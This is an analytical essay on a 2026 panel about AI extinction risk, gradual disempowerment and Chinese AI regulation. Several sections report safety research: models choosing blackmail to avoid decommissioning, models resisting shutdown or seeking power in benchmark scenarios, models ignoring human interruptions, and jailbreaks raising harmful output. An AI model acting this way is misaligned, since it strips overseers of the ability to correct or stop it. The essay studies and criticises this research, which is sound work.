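Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, separates two routes to extinction: a quick "rogue AI" event and a gradual loss of influence. He had helped to develop the idea of the gradual route as a co-author of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI does nearly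 all the work better and more cheaply, people lose their influence in roughly the order Krueger gave:

- **Relevance.** Companies that insist on human workers and human approval lose to competitors that let AI decide.
- **Power.** A government that lives on taxes from AI profits depends less on its citizens' work and has less reason to listen to them. Companies made rich by AI also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.
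- **Basic resources.** AI systems and the businesses that run them outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so even necessities become unaffordable.

People could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems is not enough. For the same reason, most objections to the shutdown argument do not apply here. This argument instead assumes that AI will outperform people at almost everything, and that people will fail to protect themselves through politics while they still have votes and money.

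The second assumption is open to doubt. Governments could redistribute the profits, or people could own shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder outcome in which people stay rich and lose only their influence. Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough test of what happens when a state does not need its citizens' labour. Some are autocracies, as the theory predicts, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, is still a healthy one. This suggests that countries should build strong institutions first.

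*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might provoke voters into stopping that progress, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for it.

Krueger's last point was that even people who claim to have a plan for controlling AI have none for a society in which AI can do all the jobs. "People depend on their work to put food on their table," he said. The claim that nobody has a plan is an exaggeration if taken literally, because economists have proposed basic incomes and public ownership for decades. It is more plausible that no government was ready to carry out such a plan. A July 2026 proposal addresses job losses and concentrated power as well as loss of control. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a verified slowdown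 by the United States and China, so that developing superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. That would allow more time to plan for such a society, but the slowdown is not itself a plan for one.

### Tegmark's two paths

Tegmark agreed with Krueger's forecast but said that people still had a choice. On what he called the pro-human path, they would build narrow, controllable AI that helps to cure cancer and lift everyone out of poverty. On the other path, the "race to replace", companies would replace people wherever it made money. He said this had already started with jobs and with relationships, as artificial companions replaced girlfriends and boyfriends. Machines would then take over decisions, he argued, because a company or country that let them decide could outcompete one that did not. Once the machines ran everything and no longer needed people, they would replace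 people altogether.

His examples differ in how much they bear on losing control. A company can shut down its artificial girlfriends at any time, however much harm they do. Handing over decisions matters most because, even if each handover is voluntary, after enough of them nobody may have the knowledge or authority to take the decisions back.

Tegmark had offered much the same choice at a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, where he called the good kind "tool AI", as Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute Tegmark founded, gives a more exact test in his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He asks whether a system is autonomous, general and highly capable. Systems with only one of these properties are the least worrying, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly but does nothing else. Systems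 with two are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre wants to avoid combining all three. Today's best AI agents are already general and partly autonomous, and they are becoming more capable, so companies would have to change direction to follow his advice.

The line between narrow and general AI is harder to draw in medicine, Tegmark's favourite example. A narrow system can predict the shape of a protein, but finding a cure also requires choosing what to study, designing experiments and running trials. The more of that work people hand to an AI, the more it resembles the general, autonomous agent that Tegmark wants to avoid. He said narrow AI could deliver its benefits within "years or decades", a difference that matters a great deal to people who are ill now.

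Tegmark told the audience to worry less about what machines would do once people were no longer in charge, and more about staying in charge. Because nobody can show that a superintelligence would be safe, he could argue for the pro-human path without proving that one would be hostile. He still had to show that people would not give up too much by doing without one, but he offered no evidence about how much of the benefit narrow AI could deliver.

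## Zeng Yi on where dangerous AI behaviour comes from

Tegmark and Krueger traced the danger to an agent's goals. Zeng traced it to people: how they misjudge AI, what they let it decide and what it learns from them. Over the evening he made five claims:

1. Current AI processes information without understanding it, so people who misjudge it already face catastrophic risk.
2. People lose control when they hand decisions to AI, or when they can no longer perceive whether, when and how to intervene.
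3. Mathematics suggests that nobody can build a 100% safe AI, so people can only maximise its safety.
4. AI is a mirror, and all the dangerous things it does come from human behaviour recorded in its training data.
5. A superintelligence could be deeply altruistic if people learn to set it a better example.

Zeng's account of how people lose control is hard to dispute. His appeal to mathematics proves much less than he suggested, and experiments from 2026 support only part of the mirror claim.

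### Misjudging today's AI

Zeng said that companies want people to believe AI really understands, and sometimes persuade people it is conscious and has emotions. He had told a journalist that AI has no real emotions, and the journalist did not believe him. In Zeng's view, AI is a powerful information processing system that does not know what people mean by love, so nobody knows when or how it will hurt them.

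Zeng had already explained why he denies that AI understands anything. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that understanding requires thinking, and that thinking requires a sense of self, which current AI lacks. They cite Descartes' "I think, therefore I am". Many philosophers would reject this argument, and there is no agreed test for understanding.

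The warning is sound even without the philosophical argument. A hospital might let a chatbot decide which patients to treat first because it discusses symptoms fluently. The chatbot may make mistakes that no doctor would make, and staff who assume it thinks like a doctor will not look for them.

A mistake like that could kill patients, but it would not threaten humanity. Misjudgement could cause a catastrophe only if people trusted AI with a much bigger decision, such as Zeng's example of how to use nuclear weapons. He said AI is already hard to control, so there is no reason to let it make that decision.

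### Handing over decisions

With older AI and the first language models, people decided whether and how to use the output. Zeng said that people now let AI make some decisions itself. Even where people keep the final say, he said, AI may work too fast or too obscurely for them to notice a danger.

A bank employee who had to approve 5,000 AI-proposed transactions an hour would have less than a second for each one. She could still approve them, but she wouldn't really be deciding anything.

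This part of Zeng's case doesn't depend on an AI resisting shutdown or wanting anything, so most of the objections to Krueger's case don't apply to it. It also suggests a remedy, which is to leave some decisions to people and slow those decisions down enough for people to make them. Companies may refuse because of the competition Tegmark describes, since the bank could lose customers to a faster one.

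### Gödel, Turing and the perfectly safe AI

Zeng's third claim concerns the German mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to put mathematics on a perfect foundation, one that was complete (every true statement has a proof), consistent (no proofs contradict each other) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can settle any question). In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some true statements cannot be proved from them. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the mechanical procedure cannot exist.

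Zeng said that completeness, decidability and consistency do not hold. This overstates Gödel's result, because Gödel found no contradiction in arithmetic. Zeng concluded that "maybe we cannot create a 100% safe AI", and in the next sentence called this a scientific fact.

Turing's work on what we now call the halting problem is the most relevant part. He showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Henry Rice later extended this result to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

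The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose someone sells a perfect safety checker, which can examine any program and say whether it will ever delete the user's files. A mischievous programmer writes a program that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on its own code.
2. If the checker answers "safe", it deletes the files.
3. If the checker answers "unsafe", it stops without touching them.

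Both answers are wrong, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

But it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Anyone who reads the code of a program that prints "hello" and stops can prove that it will never delete a file. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a much harder proof, checked by computer, that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A checker can also return "don't know", and a company can refuse to run any program the checker doesn't approve. The company would reject some safe programs, but it would never run one that deletes files. Gödel's and Turing's results therefore don't rule out a provably safe AI, though someone would have to design one whose safety can be proved.

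There are better reasons to think that safety can only be maximised. A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Never deletes files" is exact, but nobody has turned "never harms people" into mathematics. People wrote the several thousand lines of code in seL4 for other people to understand, whereas developers "grow" a large AI model, as Tegmark explained. Harm also depends on the world outside the program. An AI might recommend the right dose to a nurse who misreads it, and no proof about the AI's code would prevent that.

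That leaves testing, which Krueger said cannot show that an AI is safe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their tests for blackmail and sabotage. They concede that this does not guarantee safety in every situation.

Zeng is probably right about present methods, then, but the obstacle is an engineering limit rather than a theorem, so engineers may overcome it. Nobody demands perfect safety of bridges or aircraft. People accept a small risk of a plane crash partly because they can investigate it and build a better aircraft, but with a superintelligence they might not get a second attempt.

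### "AI is a mirror"

After Tegmark described the AI that resorted to blackmail, Zeng said that such behaviour is "not really from AI". He said his institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threat, each with a counterpart in human society. He argued that AI learns these behaviours from human data and reproduces them, and predicted that it could eventually use every harmful behaviour that people have ever used.

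The 94 classes come from a set of safety tests that Zeng helped create. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into 20 broader groups called pillars. Seven pillars cover basic safety issues, such as hate speech, privacy and agents that exceed their instructions. Five cover newer or larger risks, including robots, scientific research and threats to human survival. The other eight cover industries such as finance and healthcare.

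The researchers wrote some tests themselves, borrowed others and adapted existing exams. To test for flattery, for example, they added a remark to an exam question saying that the user believed a wrong answer, then checked whether the model agreed. They tested 22 models and used one of them, GPT-4o, as the main judge of the answers. On some tests they also tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules.

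Their main findings were:

- All but one of 18 models produced harmful content less than 5% of the time when asked directly. With jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4% to 33%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to zero.
- GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model failed every test of whether they would obey a human who interrupted a long task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of them.
- In scenarios about seeking power or resisting shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers 97% of the time and GPT-5.2 never did.

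GPT-5.2 never gave an unsafe answer about resisting shutdown, but it also never properly obeyed an interruption. The tests differ in several ways, but one explanation is that a model's answer about an imagined situation poorly predicts how it behaves in the middle of a task.

Tong and colleagues do not map the 94 risks to human behaviour. The closest they come is to say that researchers drew on game theory and social psychology, among other things, when they wrote the first test cases. Some risks are easy to match, since people flatter their bosses and pretend to be bad at jobs they don't want. Others are harder, such as an AI that copies itself onto other computers, or the energy and water that AI consumes. Zeng may have done the mapping elsewhere, but the benchmark is not evidence for it.

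It is weak evidence about AI's own inclinations too. Tong and colleagues write that models "spontaneously" deceive in strategic games. But in the manipulation test they instructed the model to be manipulative, and 15 of the 22 models obeyed every time. In the bluffing test, the judge checked whether the model had carried out the bluff specified in the scenario. Bluffing on request shows that a model is obedient and good at bluffing, but it is little evidence of what would lead the model to bluff unprompted.

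### Copying people or solving the same problem

An AI may behave like a person because it copied people, or because it faced the same problem and arrived at the same solution. Omohundro's reasoning about shutdown is an example of the second explanation, since it applies even to an agent that has never been exposed to human writing. Developers should change the training data if an AI copies its bad behaviour, but they have to change its goals if it arrives at that behaviour independently.

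Zeng's claim is too strong if he means that all dangerous behaviour comes from human data. The tomato-watering agent that put a bucket over its head had no human writing to copy. The mirror claim is more plausible for language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing. Two groups tested part of it in 2026.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small language models from scratch. The models differed only in what their training data said about AI. The researchers then gave them 4,174 situations, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would help an AI with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

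| Training data | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers based the extra documents, about 1% of the data, on the main questions. They wrote none for the held-out questions, so those questions test whether a lesson carried over to new situations.

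With two options, a model that guesses at random scores about 50%, so the difference between 45% and 51% is weak evidence of an effect. It also disappeared on the held-out questions. The effect of the good examples is much more convincing, because it is large and also appeared on the held-out questions. It persisted after all four models had gone through the same further training to act as assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples then chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary data.

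After further training, the model that had read extra documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data, which would not happen if models simply mirrored what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away later.

This experiment tests a narrower claim than Zeng's. The filter removed discussion of AI and of hostile non-human characters, but left in writing about people lying, cheating and clinging to power. The remaining 31% might come from such writing, as Zeng would expect, or from somewhere else.

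Kutasov and colleagues investigated the kind of blackmail that Tegmark described. They considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned earlier, most likely from science fiction, about how AIs behave. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

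The researchers then trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That is more definite than the research, in which the link to science fiction is only the most likely explanation.

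If so, Claude would have learned blackmail more from what people imagine machines would do to them than from what people do to one another.

The models' explanations fit Omohundro's view. One model that chose blackmail wrote that its goal was to serve American interests and that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so". It might have worked this out itself or picked it up from a story, and the experiment cannot show which.

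The two views are compatible. An agent's goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and its training data affect whether it cares about anything that would hold it back. But the rewards used in training also influence behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. As companies train agents more by rewarding results, the training data may explain less of what the agents do.

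### Ants and altruism

Sanders read out an earlier remark by Zeng that a superintelligence may one day see humans as humans see ants. Zeng had asked why it should treat people with kindness if they cannot treat other forms of life that way. He had concluded that the main obstacle to humans and AI living together "lies in the humans, not AI".

Asked what he meant, Zeng said that he respectfully disagreed with Krueger. Krueger saw the species that people have driven extinct as a forecast of what AI would do to us, but Zeng saw those extinctions as a human fault that people can correct. In Zeng's view, if people become kinder to other species, they can teach AI to be "super altruistic", and humans, AI and animals can share what he called a symbiotic society.

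The experiments on training data offer him some encouragement, since good examples changed behaviour more than anything else. But they also weaken his claim that people must improve first. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents, some showing AI behaving well and some badly, and used the good ones. If AI is a mirror, developers can still train it on examples of better behaviour than humanity's own.

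This is fortunate, because moral progress is slow and Krueger expected superintelligence within about five years. But his deeper objection, that nobody can guarantee an AI will care, still stands. The small models in the experiment chose the kind answer from a pair, which is very different from giving up one of their own goals for a person's sake.

Even if a superintelligence were kind, as Zeng hoped, it might leave people without control, just as a loving owner still decides what her dog eats and whether it has puppies. Zeng asked whether people would insist on staying at "the top of the pyramid", while Tegmark wanted them to stay in charge.

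Krueger's reply was milder than his forecast. He said disaster was probable on the present course but not guaranteed, and agreed that the future with AI could be great.

### Super Co-alignment and Wang Yangming

Zeng and colleagues describe how an altruistic superintelligence might come about. They start from the idea that human morality grew out of mammals' care for their young, which gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They want AI to develop a sense of self first, then an ability to work out what others think and feel, then empathy, and eventually moral intuition. They say developers should begin now, while AI is still controllable, as one teaches a child.

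They would also keep outside controls. Automated tests would look for signs that an AI's values had drifted, and people would set limits the AI must not cross and make the final decisions. Humans would have to change too, for example by respecting an AI's privacy. The "co" in co-alignment means that people and superintelligence would eventually agree on shared values.

The proposal is mostly untested. Its evidence includes early experiments in which agents with a form of empathy put others first, but none of those agents was close to a superintelligence. Parts of the proposal could also backfire. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that understands people's minds well could use that understanding to deceive them. They expect a superintelligence to demand a right to exist, and an AI with a sense of self and such a right might object more strongly to shutdown. They also want a superintelligence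 to stay centred on humans but predict that it will not keep conventional human values, and it is unclear how both could be true.

On the panel Zeng explained the idea through Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher of the Ming dynasty whose best-known teaching has four lines. Zeng applied them to AI roughly like this:

- Before training, AI has no good and no evil in it.
- Training on human data puts both into it.
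- Developers then try to make it know good and know evil, which is hard because it has no real understanding.
- The ultimate aim is for it to do good and eliminate evil.

Pekingnology prints the third line as "to know good and no evil", but the 2025 paper has "know evil", which is surely what he said.

Wang also taught that knowing and acting are one, so someone who fails to do what is right does not truly know what is right. One of Anthropic's results suggests something similar about AI. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples in which an AI declined to do wrong, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. The comparison is limited because Wang thought that people are born with moral knowledge, whereas Zeng thinks that someone has to build it into AI.

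### Why Zeng still supports a halt

Zeng's hope for altruistic AI is conditional, so it is compatible with his support for prohibiting superintelligence. He said such an AI would need a scientific breakthrough and real understanding, and he called the current design "ill-designed". In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he hoped that superintelligence would be "super-altruistic" but asked what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent". He said even small differences between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and it was better to slow down and make it safe first. He and Krueger would therefore both stop now, though they disagree about what might follow.

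Zeng said that perfect safety is impossible, but the prohibition could still end because he asked only for evidence that superintelligence would be "safe enough". He did not say how much risk would be acceptable.

His plan for shared values is harder to reconcile with a halt. Zeng and colleagues say that AI cannot help design those values until it reaches human level or beyond, and that even then there would be "no guarantee" of harmony. Under the prohibition, scientists would have to reach a consensus on safety by studying weaker systems, before they could find out whether a superintelligence would agree to the values that Zeng's shared society depends on.

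## Xue Lan on why rules lag behind AI and how China regulates it

Xue Lan talked about how governments can regulate the AI that companies are building now, whereas Zeng wanted to stop work on superintelligence until scientists could make it safe. Sanders asked Xue whether countries had come together on AI as they had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that they had been trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He mentioned work at the United Nations, many regional and bilateral initiatives, and the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and reached Delhi in 2026, but he thought these efforts were too fragmented.

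Xue said rules lag behind AI because the risks are uncertain, the technology moves fast, and the major AI countries are rivals. He then explained how China regulates AI despite the uncertainty and the speed. His description is mostly accurate, but nearly all the Chinese rules he and Zeng mentioned concern content, privacy and children, and do little about the risk of losing control of AI.

### Why international efforts fall short

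Uncertainty makes it hard for governments to agree on what to forbid. At a conference in July 2025, Xue said that his side had done case studies and talked to AI companies, and that the companies did not know what could go wrong with their products either, though regulators often assume they do. He called this "joint ignorance of the risks ahead", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance* (2025). Countries that wanted to ban AI that is too good at deceiving people, for example, would have to agree on how to measure deception and how much is too much, and neither question has a settled answer.

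The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. A careful regulator gathers evidence, consults experts and companies, and puts a draft through a long review. In *Agile Governance*, Xue explained to the podcast host Kaiser Kuo in June 2026 that the technology has changed by the time this process ends. Governments had more time to adapt to cars. The United States began building a modern road system in 1916, about 30 years after Karl Benz built his first car, and traffic lights and driving licences came in as more people drove. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) compares today's language models to early car engines.

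China's own rules have lagged behind AI. Its 2023 measures define generative AI by its ability to produce content such as text, images, audio and video. Three years later, companies were selling agents that could also book flights and run commands on a computer. The measures still cover the text an agent produces, but they contain no provisions specific to its actions.

Geopolitics can stop countries from acting even when they see the same danger. American and Chinese officials held a single round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The talks made no meaningful progress, and China sent a delegation led by diplomats rather than technical experts, according to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026). But later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, so rivalry does not rule out every agreement. Xue rejects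 the idea that the two countries are in an AI race.

Xue did not mention one likely cause of the lag, that powerful companies may not want regulation. At the 2025 conference, the former Greek prime minister George Papandreou said that big technology companies stand in the way of regulation, and the moderator listed concentrated power as an obstacle alongside the three that Xue later gave in Washington. Xue had told that audience he agreed with the other speakers, but on Sanders' panel he described companies only as partners.

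### Agile governance

Xue's answer to the pacing problem is agile governance. He helped to develop the idea in China, though the phrase is not his alone, since the World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) already used it as a title. His version has three parts:

- Officials should act quickly, accept that a rule will have holes, and fix them later.
- Officials and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together.
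- Officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is clear danger to the public interest.

The 2023 measures on generative AI are a good example. Officials announced a draft soon after ChatGPT set off a craze for chatbots. The draft would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), this would have set Chinese companies back by months because they had built early models on foreign ones trained on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

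The final text is milder. It still requires services to uphold socialist values, but for training data it requires lawful sources and "effective measures" to improve quality. Officials had acted quickly and then revised the rules, as Xue recommends.

His academic work is more cautious than his answer to Sanders. Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024) write in *人工智能敏捷治理实践* that most people who work on AI governance now favour agility, but that regulators lack systematic guidance on how to achieve it. Bureaucracies are also naturally bad at handling uncertainty. The paper suggests sorting AI industries by the kind of risk they pose and matching each kind with a set of policy tools, so that officials don't have to start from nothing each time.

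### Adaptive governance

Xue said China began with principles, then passed general laws, and then wrote rules for each new technology. He called this sequence adaptive governance and described it as "learning-by-doing". China did not try to write one comprehensive AI law.

Xue's committee actually published its principles in 2019, two years after the Cybersecurity Law took effect. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law followed in 2021. Legislators designed none of these laws specifically for AI, but all three affect how a company can train and run a model because they cover computer networks, data handling, and people's rights over their personal information. A recent revision added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, as Xue noted in his 2026 speech.

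The rules for particular technologies came next. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) set out the main ones:

| Technology | In force | Some of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms, let users turn off personalisation, don't use their habits to charge them unfair prices |
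| Deep synthesis (media that AI creates or alters) | January 2023 | Register influential algorithms, label artificial content |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Prevent illegal content and discrimination, protect personal data, keep children from becoming dependent |
| Humanlike AI services | July 2026 | Prevent emotional manipulation and dependence, assess safety before launch, protect children and old people |

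The generative AI measures, which seven agencies issued on 10 July 2023, took effect on 15 August, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a company breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn it, order it to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

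Xue said that China updates its regulations from time to time. In practice it often adds new ones, and the 2026 measures supplement the earlier rules. They also bring back a training data requirement that officials had dropped in 2023. Companies that offer humanlike services must use training data that complies with socialist core values.

The last layer is voluntary. Xue said that "we organized" a group of Chinese AI companies to sign an updated set of safety commitments at a Shanghai conference in 2025. He did not say what the companies had promised or what would happen if they broke their promises, so his answer gives little reason to rely on them. Companies can also withdraw such promises, as Anthropic did.

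### Five ministries, not ten

Zeng told the audience that ten ministries had jointly released the measures on humanlike AI, but only five agencies did. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation of the measures by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, lists them: the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. They issued the text on 10 April, and it took effect on 15 July.

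Zeng had probably mixed up two sets of rules. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten agencies did issue measures on AI ethics reviews, published on 2 April.

He was right about the purpose of the humanlike AI measures. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as an artificial girlfriend. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

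A company must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The measures do not cover customer service bots, work assistants or scientific research unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

### Loss of control in the Chinese rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) contains the December 2025 draft of the humanlike AI measures, which lists preventing "abuse and loss of control" among its aims. Because the text is about companion apps, "loss of control" probably means services that get out of hand, not machines that escape human correction.

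Neither these measures nor the 2023 ones require a company to test whether its AI would resist shutdown. A humanlike service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not keep the user talking. This is a kind of off switch, but it is meant to protect lonely people. The measures also tell companies to restrict or suspend a service that poses major safety risks, which a company can do only while it still controls the AI.

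The rules also apply too late in a model's development to cover some of the dangers Krueger described. The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Latham & Watkins expect the 2026 measures to exclude internal use and research too. If a model escaped from a laboratory before release, the company might face punishment under other laws, but neither set of measures would have required it to prevent the escape.

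The ethics review measures may reach further. They apply to activities and not only to public services, so they could cover a model that is still in development. Organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, and some high-risk projects also need an expert review. But the first review is internal, and the projects that Latham & Watkins describe as needing expert review are those that affect human behaviour, emotions or health.

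Chinese officials and scholars worry about losing control of AI. Li Meng, a former vice minister of science and technology, sat on a panel with Xue at a Beijing forum in March 2026 and said that people must not let AI develop the ability to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能治理* (2026). In July, Xue went further than he had in Washington. In a People's Daily interview that Pekingnology (2026) published in English, he said that loss of control was the "most concerning" type of AI risk and had already begun to emerge.

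Some Chinese legal scholars have drafted rules that address the problem more directly. A model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require companies that provide agents to let users withdraw an agent's authority and shut it down. It would also protect employees who report safety concerns. The drafts are not law, but they may influence it, since a scholar who led an expert draft of the Personal Information Protection Law in 2019 later took part in the legislative process.

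### What China has added since April 2026

The humanlike AI measures have taken effect, and China has started a pilot programme for ethics reviews in provinces and cities that already host national AI pilot zones, as China Daily (2026) reported. In the weeks before the panel, officials also published a standards system for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans. Most of this extends the existing approach to new products.

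China also promoted a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xue said in July that it would complement the United Nations by turning ideas into action. It may do so, but it also adds another separate effort, and he had complained in April that there were too many.

### Flexible rules and irreversible harm

In March, an expert told China Daily that agile governance should guide AI as signs and guardrails guide drivers, without "stepping on the brakes". People who share Sanders' fear of a runaway train will want rules that slow AI down.

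Agile governance relies on correcting mistakes. If a companion app makes teenagers dependent on it, officials can tighten the rules, and most of the teenagers will recover. But loss of control means people can no longer correct the AI, so officials might never have the chance to improve the rules.

Xue allows heavy punishment where there is clear danger, but this exception does not solve the problem. He says that neither regulators nor companies can foresee all the risks, so a danger might become clear only when it is too late. The humanlike AI measures also set low fines of their own, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. Suspending a popular service would hurt a company much more than a fine of that size.

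Xue's institute wrote a proposal on AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, with Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers. Such cooperation can teach regulators things they don't know, but it also gives companies influence over the rules they will have to follow.

Xue and Krueger both co-authored Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which makes much of the critics' case and was published in Science in 2024. The paper describes existing governance plans as ones that "fall critically short", in part because adherence is voluntary and they exclude systems still in development. It calls for developers to have to prove that their plans keep risks acceptable, and for governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI and to halt it.

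The best reply to the critics is in the same paper, which argues that rules can be both flexible and strict. Bengio and colleagues warn against inflexible laws that soon become outdated, and propose requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress is slow. A government might decide, for example, that once a model can copy itself onto other computers without help, its developer must stop training it until inspectors approve the safeguards. Officials could keep improving the test for self-copying, but the developer could not negotiate an exemption from the halt.

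China already has some of what it would need to enforce a halt. It requires companies to assess certain services before launch, it can suspend those services, and its 2021 crackdown on technology companies showed that it will act against large firms. It would still need to decide which capabilities trigger a halt and apply that rule before release.

Xue's greatest worry is that AI might start improving itself continuously without human engineers, which he told People's Daily is "a stage that must be avoided". This could happen inside a laboratory before the company had offered anything to the public, so the 2023 measures would not apply.

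## The objection to hearing Chinese experts in the Capitol

Sanders invited Xue to the US Capitol, where Xue described Chinese regulation, and several prominent Americans thought Sanders should not have invited him. Most of them complained before the discussion started, so they were objecting to who the guests were, not to what they said.

The critics had a point, since both guests advise the Chinese government and nobody asked them about surveillance or censorship. But little in the transcript supports the charge that the guests came to tell Americans how to regulate AI.

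### Who objected

- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as Responsible Statecraft reported. He said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard".
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, called China's involvement "concerning", as Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*.
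- Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Fox News that Americans should discuss AI's effects but should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in doing so.
- Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote on X that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus and had kept its founders from leaving China during the review. Sanders, he said, wanted to give China "a seat at the table".
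- The Washington Post's editorial board ran the headline "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", according to Pekingnology.
- Jack Butler, a Wall Street Journal opinion writer, argued that a government that uses its best technology to repress minorities and monitor everyone else cannot be a reliable partner on AI. Butler's *Bernie the Dupe* also compares Sanders to Americans who trusted the Soviet Union.

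Many critics mixed this objection with others. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) complains about the "platforming" of Chinese representatives and then about Sanders slowing AI down while China speeds up. Sobolik also thought that Sanders exaggerated AI's dangers. If the danger is small, or if slowing down hands China the lead, Sanders' policy is wrong whoever he invites. A month before the panel, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Sanders' proposed moratorium on data centres "idiocy" because he feared it would give China an edge.

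A person can fear AI and still distrust China. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". He sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) on his podcast, according to NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*.

### The case against the invitation

The best version of the objection goes roughly like this:

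1. Xue and Zeng hold official advisory posts, so they are not simply private scholars.
2. Beijing uses talk of AI safety to spread its own rules, which serve the Party and Chinese companies.
3. An appearance in the Capitol makes those rules look more respectable.

The first claim is true. The Ministry of Science and Technology backs the expert committee on which both men serve. Fox News quotes one of the guests, apparently Zeng, as telling TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking", though its article calls him "Li". Sanders named the committee when he introduced both men but did not explain its connection to the government.

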